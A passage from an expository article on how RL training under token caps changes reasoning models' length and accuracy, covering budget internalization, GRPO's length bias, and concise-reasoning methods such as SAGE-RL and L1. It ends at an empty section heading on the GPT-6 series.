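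The trained models hardly used the extra tokens. With 64,000 tokens available, the starting Qwen model wrote an average of 27,300 on an AIME problem, while the trained versions wrote 5,000 and 6,200. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this *budget internalization*. The trained model continues to follow the limit after the experimenter lifts it. As the token allowance rises above the training cap, the starting model writes more and becomes more accurate, while the trained model's length and accuracy level off.

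Losses were much smaller outside mathematics. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, the Qwen models trained with caps of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens fell 9.1 and 2.2 points behind the starting model at 64,000 tokens. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, they fell 9.0 and 1.0 points behind. The model with the 8,000-token cap wrote far less than the starting model, using 4,560 tokens instead of 11,150 on GPQA and 8,310 instead of 38,320 on LiveCodeBench. Nemotron, trained with a cap of 2,000 tokens, gained 4.0 points on GPQA. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that these tests often need less extended reasoning, so the starting model wastes many of its tokens.

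The one-point loss in programming is probably an underestimate. The starting model left 45% of its LiveCodeBench responses unfinished even at 64,000 tokens. When Zavidnyi and colleagues interrupted those responses and made the model write its program immediately, its score rose from 44.4% to 54.3%. The model trained with a cap of 8,000 tokens finished every response and scored 43.4%, about 11 points below what the starting model could score with a similar budget.

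### Four measured accuracies

Zavidnyi and colleagues also tested one of the Qwen runs with a cap of 8,000 more thoroughly, sampling 16 responses to each AIME problem. Its scores fill the four-cell table with measured values:

| | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | Effect of the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 9.2% | 78.8% | +69.6 |
| Trained weights | 50.4% | 56.5% | +6.1 |
| Effect of training | +41.2 | −22.3 | |

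The interaction is 56.5 − 50.4 − 78.8 + 9.2 = −63.5 points. Training and a larger budget each raise accuracy a great deal on their own, but their combined gain is far smaller than the sum of their separate gains. Training lowered accuracy at the larger budget, which neither overlap between the two causes nor a ceiling on accuracy would explain, since these could only shrink the benefit of training towards zero.

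Going from the starting model at 8,000 tokens to the trained model at 64,000 raises accuracy by 47.3 points. If training comes first, it contributes 41.2 points and the larger budget 6.1. If the budget comes first, it contributes 69.6 points and training takes away 22.3. The Shapley values average the two orders:

training's share = ½ × (41.2 − 22.3) ≈ 9.5

budget's share = ½ × (69.6 + 6.1) ≈ 37.9

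These shares add up correctly, but the average of 9.5 is misleading. It makes training look slightly helpful, when training greatly improves accuracy at one budget and greatly reduces it at the other. A developer whose product allows 8,000 tokens should use the trained model, but one whose product allows 64,000 should keep the starting model, and the average would lead this second developer to the wrong choice. Measuring accuracy in log-odds wouldn't remove the reversal.

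### Tokens allowed and tokens written

Each column of this table gives the models the same token budget, but they don't have to use all of it. At a budget of 64,000 tokens, the trained model writes about 6,000 and the other model about 27,000. The trained model's small gain from the larger budget also reflects how little more it wrote. In the main runs, raising the budget from 8,000 to 64,000 lengthened its average response by only about 600 tokens.

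To compare the two models at the same length, we need the starting model's accuracy when it writes about 6,200 tokens. When Zavidnyi and colleagues forced the starting model to answer, it scored 9.4% with an average of 4,180 tokens and 21.7% with 8,090. A straight line between these points, with tokens on a logarithmic axis, gives about 17% at 6,200 tokens. The trained model scored 53.7% at that length, about 37 points higher.

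This allows a rough division of the loss at 64,000 tokens, using the averages from the main runs:

| Step | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, about 27,300 tokens | 78.3% | |
| Starting model, about 6,200 tokens | 17% | −61 |
| Trained model, about 6,200 tokens | 53.7% | +37 |

Training made each token much more productive but cut the number of tokens by more than three quarters, and the cut had the larger effect, so accuracy fell. The figures are approximate because the starting model, when forced to answer early, had no chance to plan for a short response, and because only the average lengths match. Dividing the loss in the other order would require the trained model's accuracy at 27,300 tokens, a length it never reached.

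### Learning to finish

Some of a trained model's advantage at a small budget comes from giving an answer before the tokens run out. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, the starting Qwen model failed to finish 95% of its AIME responses, compared with 33% for the version trained under a cap of the same size.

Forced answers show how much this matters. Zavidnyi and colleagues made the starting model answer after 4,000 tokens of reasoning and compared this with ordinary truncation at the same total number of tokens. The last column of the table gives the score of the model trained with a cap of 4,000 and tested at 4,000:

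| Test | Starting model, truncated | Starting model, forced to answer | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.6% | 9.4% | 35.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 4.0% | 60.3% | 67.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 5.3% | 19.8% | 31.1% |

Forcing an answer added 8.9 points on the AIME and 56.2 on GPQA. This cut the trained model's lead on GPQA from 63 points to 7, so most of its apparent advantage there came from finishing in time. Its lead on the AIME fell only from 35 points to 26, so it must also have reached right answers in fewer tokens.

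Guessing alone could account for up to about 24 of the 56 points on GPQA, because each question has four options and nearly all the starting model's responses were unfinished at 4,000 tokens. Forcing answers only from the starting model also favors it in the comparison. The trained model still left 22% of its AIME responses and 44% of its programs unfinished at this budget, and it might also have scored higher with forced answers.

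Some responses remain unfinished even when the token limit is raised. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) examined why accuracy fell among the versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 that wrote the longest responses. Doubling the test limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens barely changed the fall in accuracy or the share of unfinished responses. The paper concludes that truncation isn't the main cause. The test does rule out a limit that was slightly too low, but responses that exceed both limits still score zero, so failing to finish may still explain part of the fall.

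### Making the trained model continue

If training had only taught the model to stop early, making it continue might restore the lost accuracy. Zavidnyi and colleagues tried this with the Qwen model trained with a cap of 4,000 tokens. They discarded its final answer and added "Wait" to make it continue, up to four times per response. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, the model wrote about 2,600 more tokens per AIME problem, but its accuracy there didn't change. It gained 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, continuing lowered its AIME accuracy by 36.1 points, presumably because the extra reasoning used up the space for an answer.

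Zavidnyi and colleagues take this as a sign that training "genuinely compresses the reasoning" and doesn't merely end it sooner. The fixed-length advantage of about 37 points supports this claim. The failure of inserting "Wait" is weaker evidence that the model can no longer use long reasoning. Even after four insertions, the average response was under 8,000 tokens, less than a third of the starting model's usual length. Inserting "Wait" at fixed points can also disrupt good solutions, as it did when Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried it on a raw model. A better way of prompting long reasoning might still recover some of the loss.

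Telling the model its budget in words didn't control the length of its reasoning well either. When Zavidnyi and colleagues told the starting model that it had 4,000 tokens but allowed it 64,000, it still wrote 23,400 on average, down from 27,300, and its accuracy stayed at 76.1%. So experimenters can't measure the starting model's accuracy at short lengths just by asking it for shorter reasoning.

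### How unfinished responses teach a model to stop

The effect of a cap depends on how soon the starting model reaches right answers. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) writes T for the number of tokens until a response first contains a correct solution and H for the cap. The chance of success on a problem is then:

q = P(T ≤ H)

A response cut off by the token cap gets no reward, even if it would have reached the right answer soon after. Given 64,000 tokens, the starting Qwen model solves 77% of the DeepScaleR problems, but 79% of its responses don't finish within 8,000. Many responses that would have been right therefore get no reward.

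Suppose the model writes eight responses to a problem. Two finish within the cap and are right. The other six run out of tokens, though four of them would have reached the right answer with more room. GRPO then makes the two short responses more likely and the six long ones less likely, and it penalizes the four that would have been right as much as the two that would not. Under the cap, the selection that favored longer responses in R1-Zero therefore favors shorter ones.

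Zavidnyi and colleagues tested this explanation by changing one part of the training at a time, always with Qwen and a cap of 8,000 tokens. The table gives the change in AIME accuracy relative to the starting model. (The 41.3 is the 41.2 calculated above, without the rounding.)

| Change to the training | At 8,000 tokens | At 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | +41.3 | −22.3 |
| Easier problems (24% unfinished at the cap) | +11.6 | −6.8 |
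| Harder problems (99% unfinished at the cap) | +34.2 | −24.2 |
| Ignore unfinished responses | +29.2 | −19.1 |
| Extra penalty just before the cap | +35.0 | −28.8 |
| Force an answer from unfinished responses | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| No division by response length | +39.3 | −23.1 |
| Stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model | +23.2 | −8.6 |

The loss was smallest when few responses hit the cap, or when responses that hit it could still earn a reward. Ignoring unfinished responses helped little, probably because only responses that finished within the cap could then earn a reward, so training still favored short ones. Removing GRPO's division by response length made almost no difference, which rules out that known flaw as the main cause here.

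Forcing answers during training nearly eliminated the loss at 64,000 tokens, but it also eliminated the gain at 8,000. With an answer guaranteed, training did not push the model to finish in time, and the test then scored its unfinished responses as wrong. This suggests that much of the original 41-point gain depended on the pressure to finish. Forced-answer training may still have taught the model something. Zavidnyi and colleagues report the trained model's accuracy only under ordinary truncation, and it might have outperformed the starting model if both had been forced to answer.

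Imitation can produce the same loss without RL. Zavidnyi and colleagues collected two sets of the starting model's own correct responses, all with at most about 4,000 tokens of reasoning, and trained a separate copy of the model to imitate each set. In one set, the responses had ended naturally. For the other, they cut off the model's reasoning at 4,096 tokens, forced an answer, and kept the response if the answer was correct.

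| Responses the model imitated | At 8,000 tokens | At 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ended naturally | −1.4 | +4.3 |
| Cut off, then forced to answer | +9.3 | −38.4 |

The copy trained on cut-off responses lost more accuracy at 64,000 tokens than the RL-trained model did. So examples that stop in the middle of the work can teach a model to stop too soon, while short examples alone don't. The two sets of examples may also differ in difficulty, since a model tends to finish easy problems quickly. Imitating short solutions to easy problems may not change how it approaches hard ones.

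Each version in these two tables comes from a single training run, and with 60 problems most scores are uncertain by roughly 10 points, so small differences between rows mean little. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap between a loss of 22 points and one of less than 2, or for the 38-point loss from imitating cut-off responses.

### When a cap does less damage

RL training doesn't always make the curves cross. Setlur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on fairly easy problems with different token caps. The version trained with a cap of 4,000 did best when tested at 4,000 tokens but gained nothing between 8,000 and 32,000. The version trained with a cap of 8,000 kept improving on the AIME up to 16,000 or even 24,000 tokens. A cap of 16,000 made learning less stable, and that version did worse at 16,000 tokens than the one trained with a cap of 8,000.

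They therefore recommend matching the cap to the problems, using the smallest reasonable budget at which doubling the tokens would multiply the current model's accuracy by no more than about 1.2. They trained on easy problems with a cap of 8,000 tokens, then on harder ones with a cap of 16,000. The final model scored 43.8% on the 2025 AIME, up from 35.5% for its starting model, and continued to improve with budgets up to 32,000 tokens.

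The caps in the JetBrains study break this rule by a wide margin if AIME accuracy is a reasonable guide to the training problems. Doubling the starting Qwen model's budget from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens multiplied its accuracy by 3.7. The ratio fell to about 1.2 only between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, so the rule would suggest a cap of at least about 32,000. The size of the loss is therefore not a reliable estimate for training runs with much higher caps. *Budget Internalization* itself includes a version trained with a 16,000-token cap and a statement of its budget in the prompt. When tested without that statement and with 64,000 tokens available, this version scored 65.0%, compared with 52.2% for a version trained the same way with a 4,000-token cap and 76.1% for the starting model.

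Developers' caps vary widely. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, raised the cap in stages from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) allowed about 12,000 tokens of reasoning in most of its experiments to save time, and more in some. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include this work, larger caps raised the accuracy that training eventually reached but slowed its early progress. A comparison made early in training can therefore make a small cap look better than it is. *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026), on a model for controlling robots, also found that a cap of 4,000 tokens hurt complex reasoning and that 16,000 gave better results, even though a separate reward encouraged short responses.

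How much of its earlier reasoning the model can see during training also affects whether accuracy keeps rising past the cap. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 in two ways, both with a cap of 24,000 tokens per response. In ordinary RL training, the model could see everything it had written. In the other method, it reasoned in chunks of up to 8,000 tokens, and after each chunk the program deleted most of the text, keeping the question and the last 4,000 tokens. Accuracy levelled off at about 24,000 tokens after ordinary training but kept rising up to 128,000 after training in chunks.

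Part of this difference doesn't come from training. Before any RL, the same student's accuracy levelled off at about 32,000 tokens when all its reasoning stayed in context, but on the AIME it kept improving beyond that when the student worked in chunks. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that a model with only recent text in context behaves as if it had more room left, so it is less likely to stop. If so, the length at which accuracy levels off depends partly on how an experimenter runs the model, even when the weights stay the same.

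### Longer reasoning during training

A cap can also affect which method a model learns. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (February 2026), Xue, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO to solve polynomial equations, using caps from 128 to 4,096 tokens. They tested it on new polynomial problems and on an unfamiliar task, evaluating expressions that mix several arithmetic operations. Accuracy on polynomials stopped improving once the cap reached 256 tokens, but accuracy on the unfamiliar task kept rising up to 4,096.

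The model learned different ways of solving the problems under the 256-token and 4,096-token caps. With small caps, it earned almost no reward until its responses suddenly became shorter, and it eventually learned to answer with little intermediate work. With a cap of 4,096, its responses grew longer throughout training. The short method worked on polynomials but transferred poorly to the other task, so someone who checked only the familiar problems would wrongly conclude that 256 tokens was enough.

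Xue and colleagues also proved that requiring a model to repeat a step can rule out solutions that fit the training data but fail elsewhere. A small case shows how. Suppose that the correct rule sends 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 back to 0, and that the training data show only the first two moves. A learner that can choose any rule might send 2 anywhere. Now suppose that it must produce each move by applying some simpler rule four times:

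- It can't send 2 to itself. After four steps among three points, every point has entered a loop, and a loop can't merge 1 and 2 into one point.
- It can't send 2 to 1. That would swap 1 and 2, but repeating any rearrangement of two points four times puts both back where they started.
- It can send 2 to 0. Applying the correct rule four times has the same effect as applying it once.

The learner therefore gets the unseen move right, although nothing in the training data specified it. Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern in looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly instead of writing out their reasoning. On a task of following a chain of references through a sequence, accuracy on familiar examples was near 100% with about two loops, while accuracy on unfamiliar ones kept improving up to about 44 loops. They don't claim that longer reasoning during training always helps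 this way, since some misleading shortcuts may survive repetition.

To check that the caps mattered through training and not just through the test, Xue and colleagues tested every model with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The pattern stayed the same, so the benefit doesn't come from a larger token limit in the test. But the models may still have written different amounts. A model that has learned to answer briefly will probably do so even with 4,096 tokens available, as the JetBrains models did with 64,000. The models trained with larger caps may have done better on unfamiliar problems because they learned a more general method, because they wrote more in the test, or both. Comparing their accuracy at equal reasoning lengths would help separate these explanations, although the general method may itself require longer responses.

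## RL training that raises accuracy and shortens reasoning

Training under a tight token cap shortened the JetBrains models' reasoning but lowered their accuracy at large token budgets. In other experiments, RL training has shortened reasoning by a third or more while accuracy held steady or rose. Extra tokens can't explain such gains, so they look like good evidence that training changes what a model achieves with each token, though the strength of that evidence depends partly on why the reasoning was so long before training.

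### How GRPO lengthens wrong answers

Some of the growth in length during RL training comes from a flaw in GRPO's formula. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but it then divides each response's contribution by the number of tokens in it. Take two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, from the earlier group in which 4 of 16 answers were right. Both have an advantage of −0.58, so the penalty on each token is:

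short answer: −0.58 ÷ 100 = −0.0058

long answer: −0.58 ÷ 1,000 = −0.00058

Each token in the long answer gets a tenth of the penalty, so training discourages long mistakes less than short ones. Wrong answers can therefore grow longer without improving. Among right answers, the division favors short ones, because each of their tokens gets a stronger push.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes a correction called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). It divides each response's total loss by the same constant, such as the token budget, instead of by the response's length. It also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation, a step that gave extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never solved. Both wrong answers then have an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. With a constant of 3,000, every token in either answer gets a penalty of about −0.00008.

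In the paper's tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, responses lengthened under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO as the reward rose, but under GRPO they kept lengthening after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this later growth and made wrong answers much shorter on five mathematics tests, without hurting accuracy. The paper also found the division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations that it examined, so the flaw isn't confined to GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, lists Dr. GRPO among the standard fixes.

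The correction doesn't remove every pressure towards length. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) argue that a longer response also adds more terms to the sum, so the division alone doesn't determine which length training favors. They prove that a negative advantage makes the model less likely to end its response at that point, the same effect Setlur and colleagues described. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) likewise found that a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer responses than one trained only on right answers.

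### A second round of training on solvable problems

If wrong answers lengthen responses and right answers shorten them, training on problems that the model can already solve some of the time should make it more concise. Fatemi and colleagues support this with an analysis of PPO. For long responses, with a setting λ below 1, they show that the average loss is roughly:

average loss ≈ −R ÷ (T × (1 − λ))

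Here T is the number of tokens, and R is positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one. With R at 1 and λ at 0.95, the loss is −0.02 for a right answer of 1,000 tokens and −0.005 for one of 4,000. Training minimizes the loss, so it favors the shorter right answer. When R is negative, it favors the longer wrong answer. The loss is divided by T because it is averaged over the response, the step that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls a bias. Without that division, the main term would hardly depend on length, so the two papers agree more than Fatemi and colleagues' objection suggests.

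The idea was tested on two models distilled from R1. Each was trained further with PPO on just eight MATH problems, for fewer than 60 steps.

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | 84.2% | 81.0% | 4,842 | 1,965 |
| 1.5 billion, AIME 2024 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 12,104 | 6,752 |
| 1.5 billion, AMC 2023 | 70.6% | 69.4% | 7,847 | 2,936 |
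| 1.5 billion, MMLU-STEM | 40.6% | 53.1% | 2,597 | 821 |
| 7 billion, MATH-500 | 92.9% | 90.3% | 3,718 | 2,041 |
| 7 billion, AIME 2024 | 53.3% | 51.7% | 10,510 | 6,632 |
| 7 billion, AMC 2023 | 89.4% | 88.1% | 5,674 | 3,220 |
| 7 billion, MMLU-STEM | 50.7% | 58.1% | 1,093 | 701 |

Average accuracy rose slightly for both models, but only because of MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and engineering questions. Every mathematics score fell by 1 to 3 points. Some of the gain on MMLU-STEM may come from clearer answers, since training penalized a response more for having no answer in the required box (−1) than for having a wrong one there (−0.5).

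The result also depends on how the model picks its tokens. The scores above come from ordinary sampling. Under greedy decoding, where the model always writes its most probable token, the second round raised the smaller model's accuracy from 70% to 81% on MATH-500 and from 13.3% to 23.3% on the AIME. The training therefore made the model more reliable under greedy decoding but no better at mathematics under ordinary sampling. Fatemi and colleagues did not test a range of token budgets, which leaves open the possibility that the trained models lost some ability to benefit from longer reasoning.

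### Training a model to follow a requested length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model to reason for as long as the user asks. They started from DeepScaleR, the RL-trained version of R1's smallest student, and added an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each problem. The reward was:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |requested tokens − written tokens|

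A correct answer that misses the requested length by 1,000 tokens receives a reward of 0.7. Training with this reward produced L1-Exact. Another 120 steps with a different reward produced L1-Max, which treats the requested length as an upper limit and may stop sooner.

Aggarwal and Welleck compared L1 with its starting model, DeepScaleR, at the same short lengths, a comparison that most of these experiments lack. They used budget forcing to hold DeepScaleR to each length. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 points higher. L1's accuracy rose about two thirds as steeply with the logarithm of length as DeepScaleR's, so its advantage shrank as the budget grew. Part of the advantage comes from L1 being given its limit in advance.

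They also compared L1 with an ordinary Qwen model of the same size, which had never learned to reason at length. Both wrote about 750 tokens per problem. Averaged over four mathematics tests, the Qwen model scored 41.0%, L1-Exact 41.2% and L1-Max 46.2%. L1-Max's lead estimates the fixed-length effect of all its differences from the Qwen model, including distillation as well as RL. But L1-Exact, which has nearly the same training, leads by only 0.2 points. L1-Exact uses about the same number of tokens on every problem, while L1-Max can use fewer on easy ones. Much of L1-Max's 5-point lead may therefore come from allocating tokens better, though L1-Max's extra training could also have helped.

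L1 wasn't tested with large budgets. The longest request was for 3,600 tokens, with a hard limit of 8,000, whereas DeepScaleR was trained with 24,000. Aggarwal and Welleck expect training with longer responses would let L1 match the original DeepScaleR, which implies L1 still falls short of it.

### Learning from the model's own short solutions

SAGE-RL is the clearest case of higher accuracy with shorter reasoning. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) first examined where right answers appear in a model's reasoning. In one example, the model reached the answer within 500 tokens and then wrote another 452. More than half of the responses they examined contained unneeded steps after the answer.

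They then designed a search method, SAGE, to find shorter solutions. The model begins several chains of thought and writes several possible next steps for each. The program keeps the chains whose tokens have the highest average log-probability. Both steps repeat until one of the chains ends its reasoning. In SAGE-RL training, two of the eight responses to each problem come from this search and six from ordinary sampling, and the reward has no term for length. If the search finds short correct answers more often, ordinary RL training makes that way of reasoning more likely.

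The table gives accuracy and average tokens for two of the four starting models, with ordinary GRPO for comparison.

| Model and test | Before | After GRPO | After SAGE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's 7-billion student, MATH-500 | 91.6%, 3,871 | 92.0%, 3,219 | 93.0%, 2,141 |
| The same, AIME 2024 | 51.9%, 11,305 | 52.5%, 8,424 | 55.3%, 6,422 |
| The same, AIME 2025 | 37.1%, 12,540 | 38.4%, 10,123 | 38.0%, 6,583 |
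| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 94.4%, 5,640 | 93.6%, 4,470 | 95.0%, 3,015 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 73.2%, 15,920 | 72.8%, 10,573 | 73.5%, 8,975 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 67.3%, 18,342 | 66.6%, 13,981 | 66.6%, 10,052 |

SAGE-RL nearly halved the length of responses from both the distilled student and Qwen3-8B. The distilled student's accuracy rose by 1 to 3 points, while Qwen3-8B's hardly changed. The largest gain was in R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student, whose accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 20.9% to 26.5% with responses 36% shorter.

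Ordinary GRPO also shortened responses, probably in part because training capped them at about 8,000 tokens. Huang and colleagues tested every model with a limit of 32,768 tokens, four times the training cap, so these gains don't depend on a tight test budget. But they used only that limit for the main comparison. If the starting models often ran out of tokens at that limit, a larger budget might reduce or reverse the gains.

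Deliberate length penalties have a weaker record. Huang and colleagues compared four methods that aim directly at shorter reasoning on the smallest model distilled from R1, and all four lowered its accuracy on MATH-500, by 1.2 to 2.8 points. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a constant penalty can even fail to shorten reasoning. Its Qwen3-4B model wrote less at first, but later in training the model's wrong answers grew longer and raised the average length.

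He and colleagues' own method, CARE, rewards or penalizes length depending on the problem. It sorts the sampled responses by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half. The reward includes a penalty for length if the shorter half does better and a bonus for length if the longer half does. They report accuracy up to 4 points higher than with GRPO and responses up to 37% shorter than the starting model's. Because these figures have different baselines, they don't show that training improved the starting model by 4 points while shortening its reasoning by 37%. They also don't show what happens at larger budgets.

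### Shares below zero and above 100%

When accuracy rises while length nearly halves, accuracy per token rises too, but the model hasn't necessarily become more accurate at any given length. Suppose half of a model's answers are short and right 60% of the time, and the other half are long and right 40% of the time. If training makes 90% of the answers short, the parity mechanism operates in reverse, and accuracy rises from 50% to 58% although neither kind of answer has improved.

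To rule this out, an experimenter needs the starting model's accuracy at the new, shorter length. If it is lower than at the old length, training must have improved accuracy at the shorter length by more than the whole gain. The distilled student's AIME scores for 2024, rounded, can illustrate this, with two invented figures for the accuracies that Huang and colleagues did not measure:

| | About 6,400 tokens | About 11,300 tokens |
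|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 45% (invented) | 52% |
| Trained weights | 55% | 57% (invented) |

The gain is 3 points. If training is counted first, it adds 5 points and shorter reasoning then takes away 2, so training's share is 167% and length's is −67%. If length is counted first, shorter reasoning takes away 7 points and training then adds 10, for shares of 333% and −233%. It is better to report the effects in points, because percentages stop being useful when the total gain is so small. If accuracy had not changed, the shares would be undefined, even though training and length might each have had a large effect.

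The same thing happens if an experimenter splits the gain checkpoint by checkpoint. Each time the reasoning gets shorter, length contributes a loss if the removed tokens were useful and nothing if they were not. Training's share of the gain exceeds 100% whenever these losses outweigh any benefit from shortening. In a run where length barely changes, length's share should be close to zero. Beam's training came close to this, since *Beam Model Technical Report* says median response length varied by less than 5% within each phase of the second half of the run.

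When RL training shortens reasoning, it also makes a different accuracy hard to measure, that of the trained model at the old length, because the model now stops too early. Experimenters can still measure the starting model's accuracy at the new, shorter length by forcing it to answer. Experiments that only shorten reasoning therefore measure the effect of length first, on the starting model, and attribute the rest of the change to training, including any interaction between training and length.

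Averages can also hide opposite effects on different problems. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model using RL with a penalty for reasoning beyond 2,048 tokens. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points on problems where the model had previously used fewer than 512 tokens, but fell by 5.9 points where it had used 2,048 to 4,095. The developers raised the threshold to 3,072 tokens to limit these losses.

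### Removing waste from earlier training

One reply to these results is that the second round of training only removes waste that earlier training created. Fatemi and colleagues describe their method in similar terms, with a first phase that improves the model's reasoning and makes it verbose, and a second that makes it concise. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same order.

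Suppose a raw model scores 20% using 1,000 tokens per response, a first phase of training raises this to 60% using 10,000, and a second phase raises it to 62% using 5,000. The second phase alone adds 2 points and halves the length, while the two phases together add 42 points and make responses five times as long. Length may therefore account for a negative share of the second phase's gain but a large positive share of the combined gain. If the developer had prevented wasted tokens in the first phase, perhaps by using Dr. GRPO, the second phase might have changed little. Its effect depends on the training before it, so we can't treat it as an independent contribution to the whole gain.

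An experiment with several token budgets supports this reply. Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025), in *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate 525 long chains of thought, then gave it RL training that rewarded short, correct answers and penalized unfinished ones. They tested the model before and after RL training on GSM8K, at five thinking budgets from 256 to 4,096 tokens. On average, the RL-trained version scored 9.2 points higher and its responses were 41.8% shorter. But with 32,000 tokens available, the two versions scored about the same. The imitation-only version could solve as many problems but often ran out of tokens first, and at the smallest budget 75% of its responses reached the limit. The wasted tokens here came from imitation training, so earlier RL training isn't the only possible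 source of such waste.

Removing waste still counts as an effect of training at a fixed length. A model that no longer repeats itself gets further in 1,000 tokens, which helps users even if it can't solve any new problems. The second phase may therefore still have been useful, even if the reply is right. But the reply does undermine the claim that shorter responses show greater mathematical ability, unless the trained model also does better when both models have all the tokens they can use. SAGE-RL comes closest to passing that test, with gains of a few points on the distilled models and almost none on Qwen3-8B.

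### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Shortening can also help directly, if the removed tokens were doing harm. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, explain how this could happen. They treat reasoning as a series of choices that together pick one answer out of N. If each of n steps chooses among m options, so that m to the power n equals N, their bound on the error is proportional to:

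n × m^(2/d)

Here d measures the complexity of the input. With 64 possible answers and d at 3, choosing in a single step gives 16. Two steps with eight options each give 8, three steps with four options give about 7.6, and six steps with two options give about 9.5. Splitting the problem makes each choice easier, but every additional step is another chance to go wrong, and beyond some point this second effect is larger. The model leaves out that real chains of thought can go back and correct mistakes, so it shows only that an optimal number of steps can exist.

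Much of the evidence that real models reason past their optimal length is weaker than it looks. Fatemi and colleagues found that the smallest model distilled from R1 averaged 3,518 tokens for correct answers on MATH-500 and 11,519 for incorrect ones, but differences in problem difficulty could explain the gap. Huang and colleagues cite a fairer comparison, limited to AIME 2025 problems that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly. On 72% of these problems, longer responses were more likely to be wrong, but they may have been long because the model was already having trouble.

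The stronger evidence comes from interventions. For example, Zhou, Rong and Lin let a model continue after it had a correct answer, and its accuracy fell slightly. Where longer reasoning lowers accuracy in this way, shortening it raises accuracy, so length's share of the gain is positive even though the model writes less. The direction of the length change and the rise in accuracy are therefore not enough to determine whether length's share is positive or negative.

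## Comparing successive generations of released models

A new release often matches its predecessor's score with fewer tokens. Models trained to reason more briefly did much the same, but in those experiments researchers knew the starting weights and changed little except the training. Between two commercial releases, the developer may have changed almost everything, and outsiders see little more than scores and token counts. People still cite these figures as evidence of what RL training achieves.

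### How a curve can move

Suppose someone tests an older and a newer model at several effort settings and plots each model's accuracy against the number of tokens it uses. The newer model's curve may lie further left, meaning it needs fewer tokens for the same score, or higher, meaning it scores better with the same number of tokens. The curve may also be steeper or level off at a higher accuracy.

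If both curves are straight and parallel on a logarithmic token axis, shifting a curve left is equivalent to shifting it up, so it makes no sense to ask whether the newer model has become more concise or more accurate. For example, if scores rise 30 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, a model that needs a third as many tokens as its predecessor for a given score also scores 30 × log₁₀(3), or about 14 points, higher at a given length.

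When the curves aren't parallel, the token saving depends on the score at which the models are compared. In an invented example, an older model scores 20% with 1,000 tokens and gains 20 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. A newer one scores 30% with 1,000 tokens and gains 30 points for the same increase.

| Target score | Tokens, older model | Tokens, newer model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
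| 30% | 3,160 | 1,000 | 3.2 times |
| 40% | 10,000 | 2,150 | 4.6 times |
| 60% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 times |
| 80% | 1,000,000 | 46,400 | 22 times |

A developer could truthfully advertise any of these savings. If the older model's accuracy levelled off at 65%, it could not reach 80% with any number of tokens, so the saving at 80% would be undefined.

Real models seem to have such ceilings. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 at medium effort 32 times on FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems. The share of problems solved at least once grew more and more slowly with additional runs and seemed to be approaching a limit below 50%. A single, much longer chain of thought might have solved more problems than these separate attempts. But GPT-5 may be unable to match a later model's score of 60%, however many tokens it uses.

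### Token savings on FrontierMath

In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI gives an example of a large shift left. OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, needed about 43 million output tokens at high effort to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath. GPT-5.2, released that December, needed about 5 million at low effort for a similar score. That is 8.6 times fewer tokens, but the cost fell only about threefold, because each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much.

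The comparison uses one point from each curve, and the choice of points probably makes the saving look large. Curves tend to flatten at high effort, as GPT-6 Astra's did. If o4-mini's curve flattened too, it could have scored a point or two below 27% with perhaps half the tokens, and the saving at that score would have been much smaller.

### The GPT-6 series

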